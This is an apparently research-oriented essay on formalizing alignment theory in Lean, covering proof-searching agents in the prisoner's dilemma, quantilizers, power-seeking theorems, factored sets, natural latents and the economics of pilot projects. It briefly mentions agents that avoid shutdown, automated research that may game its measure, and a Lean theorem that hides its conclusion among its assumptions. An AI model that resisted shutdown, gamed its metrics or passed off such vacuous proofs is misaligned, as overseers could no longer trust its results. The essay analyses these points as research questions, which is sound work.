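DIMCID(k), short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects. It is meant to defect preemptively against opponents that would exploit it. The 2022 paper gives mutual cooperation as the outcome of DIMCID against CooperateBot, in an exercise marked as easy.

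That answer is wrong for large k. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "its opponent defects". DIMCID searches for a proof that not-p implies q, which is equivalent to "p or q". A proof of p alone would therefore make DIMCID defect, so p is self-fulfilling and, by bounded Löb's theorem, true whatever the opponent does. In the published example the opponent is CooperateBot, which never defects, so DIMCID is searching for a proof that it will itself defect, and it finds one.

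For unlimited proof search, the whole argument fits in a few lines of Lean, using `Box` and `loeb` from the proof about two FairBots:

```lean
theorem dimcid_defects (p q : Nat → Prop)
    (h : ∀ n, p n ↔ Box (fun m => p m ∨ q m) n) (n : Nat) : p n :=
  loeb p (fun k hp => (h k).2 fun m hm => Or.inl (hp m hm)) n
```

The theorem has no assumption about `q`, which is how the irrelevance of the opponent shows up in the code.

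The limited version needs a little more care than Duclaux and colleagues take in their printed proof. They pass from a proof of p with at most k symbols to a proof of "p or q" with at most k symbols. But "p or q" is longer than p, and deriving it takes extra steps, so a proof of p that just fits the limit may not leave enough room. Starting from proofs of at most k/2 symbols fixes this for large k, and Critch and colleagues do this in similar proofs. The kernel would have rejected the step as printed, so the Lean proof must handle it correctly.

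Duclaux and colleagues conclude that DIMCID behaves just like DefectBot. This is true against each opponent once k is large enough, but no k is large enough for every opponent. In S a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence must name the opponent. Only finitely many proofs have at most k symbols, so DIMCID(k) can find proofs about only finitely many opponents, and it cooperates with all the others. For the same reason, DupocBot(k) defects against all but finitely many programs, however cooperative they are. Critch had avoided this problem in 2016 by giving his version of FairBot a limit on proof length that increases with the length of its opponent's code.

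The result about DIMCID immediately settles another open problem from the 2022 paper. For large k, DupocBot and DIMCID defect against each other, because DIMCID defects and DupocBot therefore can't prove that DIMCID cooperates.

Neither this argument nor the exchange of actions needed a computer. The refutation of the exercise uses only a lemma from the paper that contains the exercise, so a careful reader could have found it in 2022. Probably nobody published it sooner because nobody had to write down exactly what DIMCID searches for. Formalization requires this from the start, and here it helped well before the long proof was finished.

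### Nine pairs that depend on consistency proofs

Twelve programs form 78 pairs. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome for 69 pairs and reduced the other nine to an open question about the lengths of proofs. Some of the 69 outcomes hold for every k and the rest only for sufficiently large k, as stated in each theorem.

The nine are difficult because a program may need to prove that another program's search fails, and such a proof can be longer than the search allows. Suppose a program searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A proof would make the program cooperate, which would make the proved statement false. So there is no such proof, the search fails, and the program defects. The statement that the program defects against itself is therefore true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

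One of the nine pairs is DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is literally CupodBot(k). Its proof search fails against DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if there is a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot exploits CupodTrollBot.

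If CupodTrollBot compared the two source codes directly instead of searching for a proof, then for large k DupocBot could presumably prove what CupodTrollBot does, and both would cooperate. Modal agents with unlimited proof search treat two opponents alike if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponents always act alike. With limited search, how a program reaches its decision may also matter.

The underlying question is how long a proof S needs to show that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S can prove this for any given n by checking the finitely many candidates, but that proof is enormous. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols for some ε above 0. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result on whether about n symbols are enough. For each of the nine pairs, they prove that if the required search succeeds, about k symbols are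 enough when n is slightly below k.

All nine pairs include either DupocBot or CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Both cooperate only after finding a proof, so both do badly against an opponent that cooperates only because a search failed. CIMCIC against CupodBot, another of the open problems from 2022, has three possible outcomes, depending on two such searches. The paper reduces this problem to the question about consistency proofs but doesn't solve it.

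A computer is more useful for these results than for the two short arguments. The reductions allow only a few extra symbols, on the order of (log k)², so a loose estimate would make them useless. People are bad at keeping track of such margins, as the printed proof about DIMCID shows. Most of the 69 settled outcomes are individually simple, and the main benefit of checking them is not having to worry about a mistake somewhere in the matrix.

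Critch and colleagues also asked whether a limited version of PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues answer by defining one that uses the same k for both of its searches. This answer is rather weak, because PrudentBot is interesting mainly for cooperating with itself while defecting against CooperateBot. The new version defects against CooperateBot, but whether it cooperates with itself or with DupocBot depends on the same open question. The original PrudentBot avoids this problem by using the stronger theory PA+1 for its second condition. A limited version could probably do something similar by allowing exponentially more symbols for the second search, since a proof that rules out every short contradiction one by one would then fit.

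## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Three of the six bodies of theory have a formal version, and the other three appear to have none.

| Case | Formal version | Hardest step | Prerequisites | What others could reuse | Errors and new results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantilizers | none public | existence and optimality when actions tie | finite sums | little beyond finite distributions | a published definition that fails when actions tie |
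| Power-seeking | none public | optimal behaviour as the discount rate approaches 1 | finite MDPs, integrals, Markov chains | values and visit distributions for MDPs | a false counting lemma, harmless where the paper uses it |
| Finite factored sets | none public | getting from independence back to orthogonality | finite products, polynomials | a direct proof of the d-separation theorem | a circular derivation, and a gap when there are no factors |
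| Cartesian frames | HOL4, 2021 | fitting frames of any size into a typed logic | almost none | statements with their side conditions | a claim that was trivial as printed |
| Modal agents | Lean 4, 2026, at least in part | derivability conditions for Peano arithmetic | coding of proofs, provability logic | the link to arithmetic, if Berns's library has it | a wrong proof outline for a true claim |
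| Agents with limited proof search | Lean 4, two versions in 2026 | bounding the length of proofs about proofs | the same coding, plus proof lengths | the proof system and bounded Löb's theorem | a refuted exercise, two open problems settled |

The last column is weaker evidence for proof checking than it looks. The people formalizing the theory found the entry themselves in only two cases, Cartesian frames and limited proof search. The other errors can be found by reading the papers as closely as formalization would require. None of the six cases has a record of the kernel exposing an error by rejecting a proof.

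### Where the cost comes from

The length of a proof on paper is a poor guide to how much work it takes to formalize. Limited proof search comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it has two short arguments about the same programs in the same proof system. The argument about two DupocBots needs all of the 96,000 lines about proofs of proofs, while the argument about DupocBot against CupodBot needs none of them.

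Counting a proof's assumptions doesn't help much either. Critch and his co-authors place four conditions on the proof system. Duclaux and colleagues met two of them with almost no work and never used a third. All 96,000 lines went to the fourth, which is about checking proofs inside the system.

Modal agents fit the pattern too, since the three-step proof that two FairBots cooperate relies on derivability conditions that are laborious to prove. The half-page counting argument about power-seeking takes about a dozen lines of Lean for a retargetable decision rule, but to apply it to average reward, someone must first develop a theory of long-run behaviour. Quantilizers are consistent with the pattern but hardly test it, because their proofs are short and assume almost nothing.

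Finite factored sets are a partial exception. Mathlib already has the polynomials needed for the converse of the fundamental theorem, so most of the estimated thousand or more lines would come from the argument itself, which is also long on paper. Cartesian frames are a different kind of exception, because Kumar's hardest problem came from HOL4's logic and would not arise in Lean.

A better way to estimate the work is to list everything a proof takes for granted and look up each item in the library one plans to use, with particular attention to phrases like "the system can verify that". For a theorem a page or two long, this takes perhaps a day, and it would have identified the labor-intensive condition on limited proof search before anyone wrote any Lean.

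### Cheap cores and expensive remainders

Five of the cases have a core that someone could formalize quickly and a remainder that would take much longer. Cartesian frames don't divide this way in Lean, where finite and infinite frames need the same proofs.

For quantilizers, the easy part is the finite part, because continuous action spaces bring in measure theory. The same is roughly true for power-seeking. For factored sets, the converse is harder than the other direction even on finite sets, and infinite spaces are harder again. The forum post *the fundamental theorem for measurable factor spaces* proves the theorem for spaces that have finitely many factors but may have infinitely many values for each. The proof cannot use the finite structure and has to work from the axioms of measurable spaces, so the difficulty arises even with finitely many factors.

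Limited proof search does not fit the description. Its programs are finite, and for any given k there are only finitely many proofs to search, yet this case has by far the largest remainder. "Formalize the finite results first" is therefore bad advice if taken literally. For modal agents, the division is between calculating what the formulas do on the chain of worlds and showing that the formulas describe proofs in arithmetic.

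A pilot that stops at the core may carry a theory's name but leave out its best-known result. The quantilizer's safety guarantee is in the core. The counting argument behind the claim that most average-reward agents avoid shutdown is also in the core, but the claim itself is in the remainder. The fundamental theorem of factored sets is partly in the core and partly in the remainder. For both kinds of program that reason about proofs, the core leaves out the main result, that programs cooperate by proving things about each other.

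### Shared prerequisites

Quantilizers, power-seeking and the easier direction of the factored-sets theorem all use probability distributions on finite sets. The definitions they could share would probably fit on one screen, so a second project would save very little work by reusing them. Power-seeking also requires definitions of policies and discounted rewards, while factored sets require histories, and neither uses the other's additional definitions. The definitions of factored spaces and Cartesian frames are closely related, but most of the theory of frames is about morphisms, which the theory of factored sets doesn't use.

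Only the two kinds of proof-based agent share prerequisites that take a lot of work, but the later project, by Duclaux and colleagues, did not build on Berns's earlier library. They needed proof lengths and a definition of how a program runs. Berns's library has neither, so they built on the logic library Foundation instead.

Foundation did save them a great deal of work. Its main results, as Reservoir lists them, include the completeness theorem for first-order logic: if a sentence is true in every model of a theory, the theory proves it. With this theorem one can show that DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot without writing out the proof that DupocBot finds:

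1. Consider the sentence "for every k, CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k)". It is true in every model of Peano arithmetic, whichever action is 0 and whichever is 1.
2. By completeness, the programs' proof system has a proof of this sentence. Call its length N.
3. Substituting a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so for large k the result is at most k symbols long and DupocBot finds it.

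This argument does not require anyone to know N. It needs a general library of logic, and an earlier pilot on quantilizers or frames would not help. Logical induction also needs codes for sentences and proofs, so it could use the Foundation library even if nobody had formalized modal agents first.

Reuse has worked better within a single project. Duclaux and colleagues extended their theory to programs that receive only a probability distribution over possible opponents, not the opponent's code. Such a program computes what it would do against each possible opponent, and cooperates if those it would cooperate with have enough total probability. The extension uses the same proof system and the same rules for running programs. It took 14,000 lines, with commits on two days.

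### Definitions that other people can use

*A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (Miller, 2026) describes directing an AI system to formalize a research result. It proposes a test of reuse, which is whether a complete proof also yields a self-contained layer of general mathematics that a wider library could absorb. A formalization of quantilizers would mostly fail, because Mathlib already has finite sums and its own type of distributions. One of power-seeking could pass if it covered discounted values for MDPs in general, and one of factored sets could pass if it included a direct proof of the d-separation theorem. Bounded Löb's theorem is the best existing candidate. Kumar's files would fail for anyone working in Lean, however good the mathematics is.

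Getting definitions into a form that others will use takes experiment. According to *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (Gusakov, Nelson and Watt, 2025), Mathlib's contributors write a candidate definition, prove standard theorems with it, and discard it if the proofs are too awkward, even if it is mathematically correct. One of the paper's examples is the continuous functional calculus, which applies ordinary functions, such as square roots, to matrices and more general operators. The first Lean version was correct, but it accepted only functions defined exactly on the operator's spectrum (a set of numbers determined by the operator), so users had to restrict every function to that set before applying it. Its replacement accepts any function on the complex numbers and returns 0 when the first version would not make sense.

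Mathlib's definition of a matroid is another example, and it bears directly on alignment theory. A matroid is an abstract version of linear independence, defined on a ground set of elements. Mathlib makes the ground set a subset of a fixed type, so deleting elements leaves a smaller matroid within that type. The more obvious design in Lean makes the ground set itself a type, but mathematicians constantly delete elements from matroids, and each deletion would then produce an object of a new type, with translations needed between old and new. The drawback of Mathlib's design is that proofs must repeatedly confirm that elements belong to the ground set. Mathlib's original definition of a graph, from around 2020, had the same weakness as the type-based matroid design, and in 2025 the library added another definition with an explicit set of vertices.

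The same mistake is easy to make with MDPs. The power-seeking examples remove a passage, and Thorstad's objection replaces one shutdown state with many. If the states form a type, each change creates a new type, which makes it harder to compare policies before and after the change. Using an explicit set of states would avoid this, but sums over a whole finite type are simpler, so both would be worth trying.

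To formalize Cartesian frames in HOL4, Kumar had to represent an agent's options as a set within a larger type. Mathlib's contributors chose the same arrangement for matroids, though they didn't have to. With this arrangement, an agent that commits to fewer options keeps the same type. The benefit is smaller for frames than for matroids, because the theory relies on morphisms to compare frames and rarely requires two of them to be strictly equal.

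Gusakov and colleagues also recommend some redundancy. Mathlib's matroids record both the independent sets and the bases (the largest independent sets), although either determines the other, and users can construct a matroid from either. A library for factored sets could also record both partitions, which suit counting, and coordinate functions, which suit proofs.

Proof agents may weaken this selection process. A person who has to work around a bad definition in twenty lemmas will change it, but an agent may just write the extra lines. Reviewers of agent-written pilots would therefore do well to check whether the proofs of easy lemmas are needlessly long, which is a sign of a bad definition.

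### Libraries that might accept the results

Two newer Lean libraries have different rules about what they accept. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a library meant to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. Its planned scope includes models of computation, logics and algorithms, and Barrett and colleagues welcome contributions from specialized research areas. Programs that read each other's code would fit there. MDPs might too, since CSLib already defines labelled transition systems, which have states and transitions but no probabilities. Barrett and colleagues consider these systems outside Mathlib's natural scope. Cartesian frames are closely related to linear logic, so CSLib's formalization of linear logic could be useful for a Lean version of frames.

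CSLib's treatment of running time would be less useful for agents with limited proof search, because their main limit is on the length of a proof. In CSLib, an author marks the steps that count, and the library adds them up. This method cannot directly prove that no algorithm is faster than a given bound.

The larger obstacle is review, because people review all of CSLib's code by hand and AI tools have only an advisory role. A hundred lines about quantilizers would be easy to review, but 159,000 lines written mostly by agents would not.

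An alignment project has already influenced CSLib's plans a little. Barrett and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found only one systematic formalization of algorithmic complexity in Lean, Geoffrey Irving's formalization for debate protocols. Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems by having them challenge each other's answers. CSLib's designers did not adopt Irving's formalization as their framework because it dealt with a special kind of randomized computation and they wanted something more general. This supports Miller's test, since it shows that a part built for one alignment theorem can be the first of its kind and still be too specific for the next user.

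In Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative's *Tau Ceti*, by contrast, AI systems write all the code and review it against published rubrics, while people write the rubrics and the roadmaps for what to formalize. Its organizers want a library of foundational material, roughly what graduate students at a specialist conference would know, and leave recent research to separate projects. Discounted values for MDPs and the d-separation theorem seem to qualify. Quantilizers and modal agents probably don't, but Lean Pool, an archive of independent projects by people or AI systems, accepts such work.

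Tau Ceti also limits each contribution to 3,000 added lines and requires contributors to merge prerequisites before submitting anything that depends on them. Under that limit, the proof about proofs of proofs would need at least 32 contributions. Dividing it up would take effort, but the contributor would have to find pieces that make sense on their own, which a proof written only to reach one theorem may not have.

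A contributor would still have to persuade people that the definitions are right. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative describe definitions formalized by AI as untrustworthy at first, and expect trust to grow as people prove more theorems with them and connect them to other mathematics. Alignment theory is at a disadvantage because very few results use the definition of a quantilizer or of POWER, whereas thousands of theorems use the definition of a group, so a mistake in it would have shown up long ago. For now, much of the evidence that an alignment definition is right has to come from small examples with known answers.

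### Theorems that prove less than their names suggest

Raphael Coelho's *formal-mathfin* (2026), a Lean library for mathematical finance, is a useful precedent for labelling incomplete results. It records 804 results from the literature. According to its introduction, 766 have full proofs, 18 restate existing lemmas, and 19 are "reduced cores" that prove less than the result they are named after. These add up to 803, but the library's list of limitations gives 20 reduced cores, which accounts for the missing one.

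Eleven of the 20 assume a structure whose fields include the textbook conclusion. Three assume a key step instead of proving it, and the other six cover only special cases. For example, one formula for an option on the larger of two assets has been checked only in the limit where the strike price is zero.

Assuming the conclusion is easy to do and hard to notice. Here is a worthless version of the quantilizer's cost bound:

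```lean
structure SafeAgent {A : Type*} [Fintype A]
    (q : ℝ) (γ Q c : A → ℝ) : Prop where
  bound : q * ∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ ∑ a, γ a * c a

theorem quantilizer_bound {A : Type*} [Fintype A]
    {q : ℝ} {γ Q c : A → ℝ} (h : SafeAgent q γ Q c) :
    q * ∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ ∑ a, γ a * c a :=
  h.bound
```

The theorem has the right name and conclusion. It contains no `sorry`, and `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual, because `bound` is an assumption of the theorem and Lean doesn't count it as an axiom. In a real library, the structure might have a dozen fields and be in another file. For proof-based agents, the corresponding shortcut would be a structure called `ProofSystem` with Löb's theorem as one of its fields. Everything proved from it would be correct, and useful to someone studying the agents, provided the name or documentation disclosed the assumption.

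Machine-written formalizations miss the intended meaning much more often when the machine also writes the statement. The models that proved lemmas about differential privacy worked from fixed statements and altered none of them, whereas Hu's system had to write its own and got roughly two in five wrong. The 20 reduced cores in Coelho's library make up 2.5% of it, but they are only the ones its contributors know about. These figures measure different things and can't be combined into a single error rate for alignment theory, but they support having people write the definitions and statements, as Duclaux and colleagues did.

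Some of the checks in *formal-mathfin* would transfer easily to a small alignment theorem. For one of its main theorems, the library keeps the statement in a short, separate file that uses only Mathlib's definitions. A tool confirms that the proof elsewhere proves exactly this statement, so a reader has to examine only the short file. That file also states that something satisfies the theorem's hypotheses, which rules out a vacuous result. The existence theorem for quantilizers rules one out in the same way.

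Neither check would flag `SafeAgent`, because its hypothesis is satisfiable. Someone has to read the assumptions and judge whether they already contain the hard part of the proof. In its rubrics, Tau Ceti tells its AI reviewers to look for this problem, along with vacuous and mistranslated statements.

Duclaux and colleagues use their build process to keep incomplete results visible. Every pair of programs in their experiments must have either a theorem that gives the outcome or a theorem that shows which open question the outcome depends on. Two of the nine unresolved pairs appear in their main simulations, where programs that score well become more common over time, so they ran the simulations under both possible answers. With all program code visible, every simulated population reached full cooperation under one answer, and 95.9% did under the other. If the library had recorded a guess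 as a theorem, nobody using it would have known to make that comparison.

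## Arguments for and against starting with the short results

The debate formalization that CSLib's designers found too specialized to adopt was a pilot in most respects. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem fairly simple and said that formalizing it was fun, taught him how Lean 4 differs from Lean 3, and put the basic setting in place in case he and his colleagues wanted to formalize follow-up results. In the protocol, two AI systems argue before a judge about the result of a randomized computation, and all three have limited computing power. The Lean version proves that the judge reaches the right answer with high enough probability. According to the package's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the formalization leaves out memory use and measures time only by counting questions to an oracle, a black box that gives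 random answers.

Manifund's funding proposal *Formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp* argues for pilots more explicitly. The project studies transformers, the neural networks behind language models, starting with how many attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in a text) a network needs to compute a given yes-or-no function. The applicants call this a feasibility test and expect four months of work to provide cheap evidence about much larger investments in automated alignment research. If it fails, they would still have six newly trained researchers and software for coordinating several AI models. They admit that results about attention heads may not combine well once the network's other layers are included.

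The Manifund proposal to formalize alignment theory lists possible targets including quantilizers, logical induction, and work by John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and the nonprofit LawZero. It doesn't order them from easy to hard, and the applicant would ask people which results they want. Several people have made parts of the case for formalizing the five short candidates before the heavier theories, but nobody appears to have made the full case in print.

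### Benefits that remain

Anyone who formalizes a definition must decide what happens when actions tie, a set is empty or an event has probability 0. Formalizing a small theorem forces these decisions within days. The usual reply is that such details rarely change what anyone believes about AI, and none of the errors in the six cases overturned a theory. The applicant on Manifund also concedes that the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. The lack of good definitions seems too broad a reason to wait, since trying to prove theorems from rival definitions is one way to choose between them. But the theorem has to fail under a bad definition. The quantilizer's cost bound is a poor choice because it also holds for an agent that picks the worst actions.

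The cost of a quantilizer proof would be almost no help in budgeting for logical induction, because reported costs vary so widely. Garg (2026) reports in *EconCSLib*, a Lean library for economics and computation, that formalizing one paper uses about a week's quota of a $200-a-month AI subscription, or roughly $50. *Clawristotle* describes two projects that cost about $6,300 over 10 days and $15,000 over 35 days. The second produced 5,061 lines at about $3 per line, some 300 times the Poincaré project's cost per line. Paying by use instead of by subscription probably explains part of the gap.

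A pilot could more usefully measure how long people take to check statements. Garg finds that errors are most common in translating a paper's statements into Lean, and his workflow puts each paper's definitions and theorems in one short file for a person to read. How long that reading takes depends on how clear the theory is, and a faster proof agent doesn't reduce it much.

Practice still has some value for people, although Irving's lesson about Lean 3 is of little use now. The appendix to *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes an author who wrote the formal statements, planned the proofs and gave Claude directions such as to use induction on the structure of formulas. Claude then worked through the cases that a paper would omit. Most of a major reorganization of the ProvabilityLogic library and the proof of a classification theorem took about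 three weeks. Someone who has never written such an induction proof would struggle to give those directions.

Examples could also help train proof agents. Duclaux and colleagues suggest rewarding agents in training based on whether the kernel accepts their proofs. But a hundred lines about quantilizers would add very little to Mathlib. Pairs of informal alignment claims and formal statements that people have carefully compared might be more valuable, because a kernel cannot produce those by itself.

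The last benefit, showing that theorems in this field can be machine-checked, mostly no longer applies. Kumar showed this in 2021, Irving in 2023, and Duclaux and colleagues on a far larger scale in 2026.

### A pilot's value in invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A project costs 100 and is worth 150 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a 50% chance of success, its expected value is

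0.5 · 150 − 100 = −25.

Now suppose a pilot costs 10 and reveals with certainty whether the project would succeed. Half the time the project goes ahead and gains 50. The rest of the time nobody starts it. The expected value becomes

0.5 · 50 − 10 = 15.

Without the pilot, the sensible choice would be to drop the project and get 0, so the pilot is worth 15.

With a 95% chance of success, the project alone is worth 0.95 · 150 − 100 = 42.5. With the pilot it is worth 0.95 · 50 − 10 = 37.5, so the pilot lowers the expected value by 5. The pilot is worth running when the chance of success is between 20% and 90%. Above 90%, it costs more than it saves by preventing failed projects. Below 20%, neither the pilot nor the project is worth starting.

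These figures assume that the pilot is perfectly informative, but no pilot is. If it approves every project that would succeed and half of those that would fail, then at a 50% chance of success it approves 75% of projects, and two-thirds of those succeed. Starting an approved project is worth 150 · 2/3 − 100 = 0, so running the pilot just loses its cost of 10. A quantilizer pilot would probably be an even worse test of whether logical induction is feasible, because it would succeed either way.

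Cheaper proof agents reduce how much a pilot can save. If the project costs 10 and the perfect pilot costs 1, then at a 50% chance of success the project is worth 65 without the pilot and 69 with it, so the pilot's value has fallen from 15 to 4. Better agents also raise the chance of success, which weakens the feasibility argument further. At a 95% chance, the pilot lowers the project's value from 132.5 to 132. At these prices, someone who wants to know whether a proof agent can formalize a theory can let it try.

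A pilot may still be worthwhile for its definitions and reusable parts. If these would save the main project 2 units, the last pilot is a net gain. Cheap agents reduce this benefit too, since they can rewrite a missing lemma at little expense, but they don't reduce the work of getting several people to read a definition and agree on it.

### What would carry over

A finite pilot would probably supply little of what infra-Bayesian proofs need. For example, *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets* considers policies π₁, π₂, … that agree with a policy π up to later and later times. Each policy gives a set of probability distributions over infinite histories, and the paper proves that these sets converge to the set for π.

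Two histories that agree up to time T are at most γᵀ apart, where γ is below 1. If a function's values on any two histories differ by no more than the distance between them, the function varies by at most γᵀ within any group of histories that share their first T steps. In a given environment, two policies that agree up to T give each such group the same probability, so the function's expected values under the two policies also differ by at most γᵀ.

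A beginner could formalize that inequality, which is a finite sum much like the quantilizer bound. The rest of the proof requires a topology on probability distributions, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric (which measures how far apart two distributions are) and the Hausdorff distance between sets. Mathlib already has the Hausdorff distance and a suitable topology. In their finite form, none of the five candidates would add to this material.

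Garg's library, EconCSLib, offers some evidence about reuse. Its probability section has 76,470 lines, and 14 of the 24 papers use it directly. The section also covers Markov decision processes, so someone formalizing power-seeking could try it, though no person has validated the shared code. Four of the 24 papers remain unfinished because they need material that neither EconCSLib nor other libraries have, and formalizing the other 20 did not produce it. Two of the unfinished papers need computational complexity theory, as does logical induction. Another needs Poisson processes and stopping times, and the fourth needs a convergence theorem for an optimization method.

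Modal agents are the closest of the five to logical induction. Levine points out that FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, whereas an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before a proof is available. A logical inductor could supply that confidence as the price of the sentence "the opponent cooperates". Both theories could use Foundation's coding of sentences and proofs.

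### Direct attempts

No formalization of logical induction or infra-Bayesianism appears to be public. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) implements infra-Bayesian agents as ordinary programs. Such code can test whether a definition is usable, with no need to prove a theorem about it.

The nearest direct attempt comes from Matthias Mayer, whose proof about factored spaces avoids unique factorization. Mayer's *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) answers a question from Kosoy, one of the creators of infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy was looking for efficient programs that predict the next letter of a sequence. One of her predictors makes few mistakes on words that can be described briefly by copying evenly spaced letters from earlier evenly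 spaced letters. Another kind of description builds a word by interleaving shorter ones, so that abc, AB and 1234 give aA1bB2c.

Kosoy proved that for a word of length n, the shortest copying description is at most about n^(1/3) times as long as the shortest interleaving one, and asked whether anyone could improve this factor. Mayer answered that a factor of 2n^(1/4) is always enough, and that for some words the factor is close to n^(1/4). Her predictor's guarantee for copying descriptions therefore doesn't give an equally good one for interleaving descriptions.

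AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the paper and wrote the Lean code, which covers all of the paper's own results except a few comparisons that rely on other people's theorems. The agents also corrected the errors that OpenAI's Codex found in three of its four full audits of the paper. Mayer chose the questions and compared the main Lean statements with the text.

Nobody formalized quantilizers to prepare for this project, which suggests that a researcher can go straight to an open question, at least when the objects are finite words and Mathlib has most of the background. The project is weaker evidence that this would work for infra-Bayesianism itself, whose basic definitions involve infinite histories and sets of measures.

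### A trusted proof that failed

Critics of pilots are right that nobody needs a computer to believe the quantilizer bound. The history of another short theorem is less reassuring. In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Given two observed variables X and Y, a natural latent is a third variable V that accounts for everything they have in common, and that one can predict from either of them as well as from both. In practice these conditions hold only approximately. The theorem is that if some V comes close, then some function Γ of X and Y, with no randomness of its own, also comes close:

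I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · (I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)).

Here I(X;Y|V) is the information X and Y share once V is known, and H(Γ|X) is the uncertainty left about Γ once X is known. The same constant C works for every distribution.

Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved this with C = 9. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result, and the post *Natural Latents* says they rewrote a paper because of it. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step in the proof that nobody could repair.

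Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, announced a new proof in Lean after about a month of work with language models. Its constant, C, was 1771. Readers soon reduced it to 698, then 96, then below 7, all in Lean. One reader also found by computer calculation that C must be greater than 2.

The discussion below the post includes one check of faithfulness that worked and one that missed a problem. A reader had formalized the same conjecture by hand before the post appeared, and a short piece of extra code showed that Lorell's theorem also implied the reader's version. Another contributor extended the theorem to more than two observed variables, read the formal definitions and was satisfied with them, but later noticed that the proof covered a weaker kind of natural latent than intended.

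### Verification and understanding

Most of the candidates belong to agent foundations, a branch of alignment theory. On one interpretation, the field aims to write specifications for good reasoning, including reasoning about philosophy itself, so that people can formally verify whether a system meets them. Defenders of MIRI's research have rejected this interpretation. They never planned to use logical induction to check a system for errors. They wanted it to improve people's understanding of good reasoning, so that developers wouldn't have to work without that understanding. They compared the field to rocket builders who lack calculus and orbital mechanics, subjects that would help them mainly by letting them know what they were doing.

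If that is the aim, a proof assistant becomes useful late in the process. Altair, in *Agent foundations*, draws a parallel with computer science, where researchers could make progress by mathematics alone once they had found a definition that captured computation. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, describes a team of five, including Garrabrant, that aims to develop new theory for understanding minds. Its current projects are about concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Gillen hopes that AI will speed up the work but is unsure how much it will help. Reviewing Lean statements would take these five people's time away from the theory.

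The natural latents case supports both sides. Lorell considered his first Lean proof unfit "for even impolite human company", so he did not write it out in prose. One commenter in the discussion argues that if the true constant is about 2, a proof with a constant of 500 probably relies on steps that explain little.

A short counterexample, written by Claude Opus 5 and posted by a reader, was more enlightening. It ruled out a stronger theorem that another reader had hoped for, in which I(X;Y|Γ) is no larger than I(X;Y|V) and the other two errors grow by at most a constant factor. Let X be a fair coin and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability q. Let V reveal X with probability λ and otherwise reveal nothing. Then I(X;Y|V) is slightly smaller than I(X;Y) when λ is small, and V's other errors add up to λ·h(q), where h(q) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability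 q. If Γ is constant, I(X;Y|Γ) is too large. If Γ isn't constant, its other errors add up to at least h(q), which is 1/λ times V's total. No constant factor is enough, because λ can be arbitrarily small.

The example also shows, without a proof assistant, why the stronger theorem fails. A function must return a single option, so it can't mix two options at random as a random variable can.

Still, Wentworth and Lorell had drawn conceptual conclusions from a proof that didn't work, so clarity and verification aren't sharply separate. Checking can also improve a proof. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the volunteers who formalized Scholze's theorem simplified its proof without fully understanding it.

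Verification will matter more if AI systems write much of the theory. Resolution, the nonprofit that Gillen's team is joining, argues that research based on theory can be automated further. One reason, given in the attention-head proposal, is that a proof can be checked independently, while an automated search for better experimental scores may only find ways to game the measure. Nobody can read every argument that AI systems produce, so checking proofs by eye won't be enough.

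Levine asks which theorems are worth proving. He cites the mathematician William Thurston, who held that the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, and adds that mathematicians should also consider which results would help humanity steer its technology. By that standard, a formal quantilizer bound ranks low. An explicit search limit above which two proof-searching programs cooperate ranks higher, since engineers could use it. As a first step, Levine suggests running a limited proof search for two specific agents in a weak logical system and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate. This would also be a pilot, and it doesn't require a formal proof.

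Proofs that take little effort can also distract people. One contributor to the natural latents project admitted to using a great many tokens on it without considering it especially important to the wider research programme. The contributor added that it had taken little personal time, which partly answers the concern about distraction.

### Borrowed authority

People may take a machine-checked theorem about a "safe" agent to prove more than it does. The kernel checks the deduction but not whether a real system satisfies the premises, and Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorems concern the premises. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* observes that several AI safety proposals are coming to depend on Lean, so misplaced trust could have practical consequences. The applicant on Manifund, who favours formalization, warns that "Just having Lean somewhere in your pipeline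 does not protect you from slop."

Formalization does make one part of the problem easier, because every premise has to appear somewhere in the code. A critic who doubts that a base distribution is safe can point to the exact assumption. This only helps if people read the code. The same applicant proposes testing how well people can spot deliberately misleading formal statements. Small alignment theorems would suit such an experiment, since a participant could read a whole statement and its definitions in one sitting.

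### Easiest, most depended-on or most doubtful

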